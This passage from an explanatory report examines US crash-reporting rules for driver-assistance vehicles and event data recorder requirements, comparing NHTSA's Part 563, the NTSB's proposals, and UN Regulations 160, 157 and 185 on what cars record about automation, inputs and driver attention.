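*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that in two other fatal crashes, the Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted why they had stopped. A car might stop in a lane because it broke down, because the driver braked or because the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there. It might also stop by design. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, slows to a crawl or stops if the driver ignores repeated alerts to look at the road. These explanations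 have very different implications for safety, but readers of the public file can't tell which one is correct.

Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. This distinction is reasonable, because a competitor would learn little from reading that a car had stopped because its driver didn't respond, while a detailed account of how the software classified an object could reveal something about the design.

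### Finding defects and ranking carmakers

NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, and the database suits that purpose because the agency doesn't need a complete count of crashes to notice a worrying one and demand the car's data. The agency says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. Reports can also mislead it, as Cruise's did, but in that case NHTSA had the video as well.

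The database is a poor basis for ranking carmakers, and NHTSA warns against such comparisons. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that even accurate monitoring data support comparisons only if the systems had similar opportunities to crash and similar chances of having their crashes recorded. The database meets neither condition. If two carmakers each had 100 reportable crashes over the same distance, and one learned of 90 and the other of 20, the first would look four and a half times as dangerous.

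Several organisations have proposed changes:

- The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers automatically of reportable crashes. It has separate proposals on what cars should record.
- Consumer Reports wants any company with the technical ability to receive data from its cars to have a duty to identify and report their crashes.
- IIHS (2026) wants monthly mileage by location, one record per crash, a ban on redacting whole narratives, and a field for the level of automation in use immediately before impact.

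In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to change the order for now. It said that mileage reporting would alter the programme's focus, and that it could request such data in an investigation. It also kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer Consumer Reports' complaint that a company can avoid notice by not looking for such information.

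Automatic notification would do the most to close the gap between Tesla and the other carmakers, but it would also make the others' crash counts jump without any change in how safely their cars drive. Researchers would then need mileage to interpret the new figures. For Level 2 cars, they would need the miles driven with the system on, separated by type of road, rather than just total mileage.

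## Rules on what vehicles must record

Companies can report to NHTSA only what someone observed or the car saved, and the law requires only some of what a car saves. Investigators of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes relied mostly on data that Ford had chosen to record. Recording rules differ mainly in how many seconds they cover and whether they include what the automation was doing. US regulators have lengthened the required recording without adding data on the automation. UN rules require that data, but only in a short recording.

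### The longer US recording

Part 563, the US regulation on EDRs, dates from 2006 and applies to cars built since September 2012 that have a recorder. NHTSA amended it in December 2024 to require more frequent readings over a longer period before the crash. The table shows the difference for a car travelling at 70 mph, or about 103 feet per second.

| | Original rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
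| Window before the crash | 5 s | 20 s |
| Samples per second | 2 | 10 |
| Readings of each item | 11 | 201 |
| Distance between readings | 51 ft | 10 ft |
| Length of approach covered | About 510 ft | About 2,050 ft |

More frequent readings help most with disputes about pedal use. The original recorder could miss a brake tap lasting a third of a second, but the new one would take at least three readings in that time. The longer window helps with crashes that develop slowly. It would have covered the last 20 seconds of the 30-second episode in Gangneung instead of the last 5.

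NHTSA justified the longer window with a study of junctions. The agency says the old window captured less than 1 percent of "total intersection event time", while 20 seconds captures up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing a junction. These figures can't measure the same thing, because a window four times as long can't record 95 times as much of the same event. They may be the share of crossings that fit entirely within each window. Whatever the figures measure, the longer recording is more likely to show a rolling stop or a car running a red light.

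### Why the new recorders are late

The amendment originally applied to every EDR-equipped vehicle built from September 1, 2027. Carmakers petitioned for more time, and in May 2026 NHTSA adopted a new schedule:

- 25 percent of each maker's EDR-equipped vehicles built in the year from September 1, 2028;
- 50 percent in the following year, 75 percent in the year after that, and all of them from September 1, 2031;
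- vehicles from small-volume makers from September 2032, and altered vehicles or those built in stages from September 2033.

NHTSA estimates that the upgrade costs $0.87 per vehicle if only the software changes and $2.20 if the hardware changes too, or $13 million to $34 million a year for the whole industry. Dividing the totals by the per-vehicle costs gives about 15 million vehicles a year. The new schedule exempts all vehicles built in the first year after the original compliance date, then three-quarters, half and a quarter of production in the next three years. Up to 38 million vehicles could therefore be built with the shorter recording.

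NHTSA estimates that the delay saves $36 million to $90 million, mainly by avoiding redesigns of existing models. But that total is two and a half times the yearly cost of the upgrade, so most of it is the money makers save by not upgrading recorders.

The manufacturers' argument about timing is stronger than their argument about cost. Saving 20 seconds of data after a loss of power may require larger capacitors and a new circuit board. A suppliers' association told NHTSA that software must be ready 18 months before production, and that new hardware might need new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory. It also pointed out that full compliance in 2031 would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress set for the rule.

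NHTSA also worried that some carmakers would switch off their EDRs to avoid breaking the rule, a possibility the main carmakers' association had raised in its petition. This is a real risk in the United States, where EDRs are optional.

The benefits are harder to weigh because NHTSA couldn't estimate how many lives better crash data would save. The carmakers' association thinks that NHTSA has overstated the benefits and that a less demanding rule could achieve similar results.

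### The missing automation data

The amended rule still doesn't require any data on driving automation. A recorder could save 201 readings of speed and accelerator position without showing whether the driver or the software was controlling the car's speed.

The NTSB has asked for this data since it investigated a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a car with partial automation. In 2017 it recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to show a vehicle's control status, and how often and for how long the driver or the system took control actions. It also recommended that NHTSA use that definition as a benchmark for the data new cars capture, and that the data be readily available to investigators. In 2020 the NTSB classified the response to these recommendations as unacceptable.

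In its autumn 2024 regulatory agenda, NHTSA planned an early notice about adding partial automation data to Part 563, but the agency dropped the plan in 2025.

In March 2026, the NTSB closed its 2017 recommendations as unacceptable and replaced them. In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record at least:

- whether the automation was available;
- whether it was engaged, and whether it had refused to engage;
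- alerts to the driver;
- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane centring and related systems.

If the EDR had recorded this data, police in San Antonio and Philadelphia could have learned from the airbag module that BlueCruise was on, without Ford's help. But the new list omits control actions, which the 2017 recommendation included. In Katy, a record of engagement and alerts might not show whether the driver or the software turned the wheel to the right.

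The NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days, by July 13. NHTSA's May 18 rule came out during that period, but it changed only the schedule for the longer recordings and added no requirement to record automation data.

In that rule, NHTSA also rejected a request from a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to adopt the institute's standard for storing automated driving data. The committee called the delay a "failure of regulatory duty" and argued that the technical work was already done. NHTSA replied that the request was outside the scope of its proposal, that Congress had told it only to set a recording duration, and that it was waiting for UN rules on automated driving.

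Those are sound legal reasons for leaving the standard out of that rule, but they don't explain why NHTSA dropped its separate plan for partial automation. Adopting the IEEE standard would not have replaced that plan, because the standard covers only Levels 3 to 5.

### What European recorders save

The European Union requires EDRs in new cars, with technical requirements set by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to the NTSB's report, European recorders must cover the 30 seconds before a crash, but the data table in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) requires 5 seconds at two samples per second, the same as the original US rule.

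The European rule requires much more information from those 5 seconds. It covers the steering wheel's angle and the status of emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and six categories of automatic steering. For automatic steering, the recorder must distinguish "off", "faulted", "on but not controlling" and "on, actively controlling". The cruise control entries are similar.

These entries can show whether a system was engaged or overridden. If a recorder showed cruise control as on but not controlling while automatic steering was controlling, the driver had probably taken over the speed while the software kept steering. Whether this happened is the main open question in the Katy crash. But according to one account, the driver held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds, so the wheel may have turned before a 5-second recording began. A recording under the amended US rule would cover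 that moment but would not show what the automation was doing.

The UNECE regulation also requires the EDR to save an event and lock it against overwriting when the car activates a safety device designed to protect someone it hits, such as a bonnet that lifts on impact. A car without such a device may still save nothing when it hits a pedestrian. The regulation forbids any means of switching the EDR off, so European makers can't avoid the rule in the way NHTSA feared.

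UN working groups are drafting a stricter version. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), a page on a regulation-tracking website, summarises a June draft that would raise the sampling rate to ten samples per second. The draft would also add to the recorded data the status of "driver control assistance systems" and the warnings from their driver monitoring. This is the UN's term for systems that help a driver with both steering and speed.

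Several other changes address problems that investigators have already met:

- **Pedal and throttle.** The current rule has one entry for how far the driver pressed the accelerator. The draft would record engine throttle separately, so an investigator could see if the throttle opened without a matching pedal reading. A false signal from the pedal sensor itself would still appear in both.
- **Emergency braking.** A demand for automatic emergency braking would trigger a recording even without a crash-level impact. Negotiators had agreed by March to save 2.5 seconds on either side, GlobalAutoRegs reports.
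- **Earlier warnings.** One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would keep distraction warnings from the last 240 seconds before a collision and drowsiness warnings from the last 600. Both of the San Antonio driver's alerts came too early for a 5-second recording.

Industry and the British government disagreed in March about how long and how often to record driver assistance data. Industry also wanted the new version to apply from 2031, while the European Commission wanted 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an August draft would let countries stop accepting new approvals under the older versions from September 2031, and the working group has scheduled this set of changes for March 2027 and another for November 2028.

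### Separate storage for automated driving

A few seconds of speed and pedal readings can't show who was responsible for driving when a car drives itself and the person may stop watching the road. The UN therefore requires a second record, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). This requirement first appeared in Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems perform the driving task while active, but the driver can override them at any time, according to the copy of the regulation on MarkLines.

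The DSSAD logs when the driver activates the automated driving system, when the system prompts the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it. NHTSA describes the entries as timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation.

If a car prompts its driver to take over and then hits a stopped truck, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) should show whether the driver had taken over before the impact, and the event data recorder (EDR) should show whether anyone braked. An investigator needs both records but may have trouble matching them in time, because Regulation 160 doesn't require the EDR to save the date or time.

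The UN group responsible for these rules decided that the storage system's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group accepted that others could also use the data to decide liability. A system designed for monitoring may therefore lack details that a court needs.

Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, extends the data storage requirement beyond lane keeping. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers cars, vans, buses and lorries, among other vehicles.

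Sources disagree on when the UN regulation takes effect. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force in about a month, while the suppliers' association CLEPA expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). The later date fits the procedure better, because a formal United Nations notice (2026) still calls the text a draft regulation and describes how governments can object or decline to apply it.

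The new regulation may also be the first of these rules to require images. Regulation 160, like Part 563, excludes audio and video from event data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed in March 2026 to require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, and that final edits in June changed the recording specifications. The published requirement may therefore differ. The images' usefulness will depend on their resolution and frequency, which were both low in Ford's images from Philadelphia.

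The United States is not bound by UN regulations of this kind, but it takes part in a parallel agreement on global technical regulations. NHTSA says that if the country votes for a global rule on DSSADs, the agency must start a rulemaking to consider the rule, though it doesn't have to adopt it.

China also has separate mandatory standards for EDRs and for automated driving data recorders. The second, GB 44497-2024, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to automated driving at Level 3 and above, so it doesn't cover Level 2 systems.

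### Privacy and access

Regulation 160 protects privacy partly by not requiring the record to include the vehicle identification number, the location, the date and time, or any information about the driver. This makes it harder to track people with the record, but also limits its use to investigators. For example, an EDR without location data couldn't help establish whether the Key Largo car was in an area where Autopilot shouldn't have been steering.

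The United States relies more on limiting who may read the data. One commenter on NHTSA's rule warned that speed, braking and seat belt records could harm owners if others misused them, and asked for clear limits on access. NHTSA answered that EDRs don't need to record personal information and that the Driver Privacy Act, the 2015 law under which the data belong to the vehicle's owner, already limits access. The IEEE committee warned that someone could plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the evidence, so it also wanted the data locked with encrypted digital keys.

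The 2015 act covers data that an EDR retains, so it gives an owner no clear claim to a file on the manufacturer's servers, such as the Key Largo snapshot. If NHTSA required EDRs to record automation data, as the NTSB recommends, the act would cover that data too. Privacy is therefore a weaker objection to recording automation status, which reveals little about a person, than to recording location or video.

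Regulation 160 leaves the methods for reading data to national and regional law. The EU regulation that applies it, published on EUR-Lex, is meant to protect the data against manipulation and make it available through a standard interface. For automated lane keeping, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers to explain how to download the stored data and how long the car keeps it (*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

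### Questions that the rules leave open

The table compares four sets of requirements against the five questions about cause. It leaves out Regulation 185 and the drafts that could still change.

| Question | Part 563, original and amended | NTSB's 2026 proposal for Level 2 | UN Regulation 160 | DSSAD under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was controlling the vehicle? | Not recorded | Whether the system was engaged | Status of cruise control and automatic steering | Activations, takeover requests and overrides |
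| What inputs were made? | Accelerator and brake | No additions specified | Accelerator, brake and steering angle | Overrides only |
| What did the system detect? | Not recorded | Inference from alerts | Inference from emergency braking status | Not its purpose |
| What did the driver attend to? | Not recorded | Inference from alerts | Not recorded | Inference from the response to a takeover request |
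| Why? | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Apart from "why", the rules are weakest on what the system detected. The software's changing labels for Elaine Herzberg were essential to explaining the Tempe crash, but none of the four rules would require a car to save them. The draft changes to Regulation 160 would add time to collision, which would at least show that the car had calculated an approaching impact. Manufacturers may reasonably want to keep detailed perception data confidential, but a rule could require the car to save it for investigators only.

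Alert records are also limited evidence of a driver's attention, because each manufacturer decides what triggers an alert. Under Ford's criteria, the San Antonio driver's repeated short glances away did not trigger one. Requiring vehicles to record gaze readings as well would let investigators apply their own definition of distraction, but it would also strengthen the privacy objection, because more of the driver's behaviour would be recorded.

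None of the four rules requires a camera aimed at the pedals, and such a camera would show only what the driver's foot did. A recorder could save which mode the instrument panel displayed, but not whether the driver noticed or understood it. In the Key Largo case, the evidence of what George McGee expected from Autopilot came from his own testimony.
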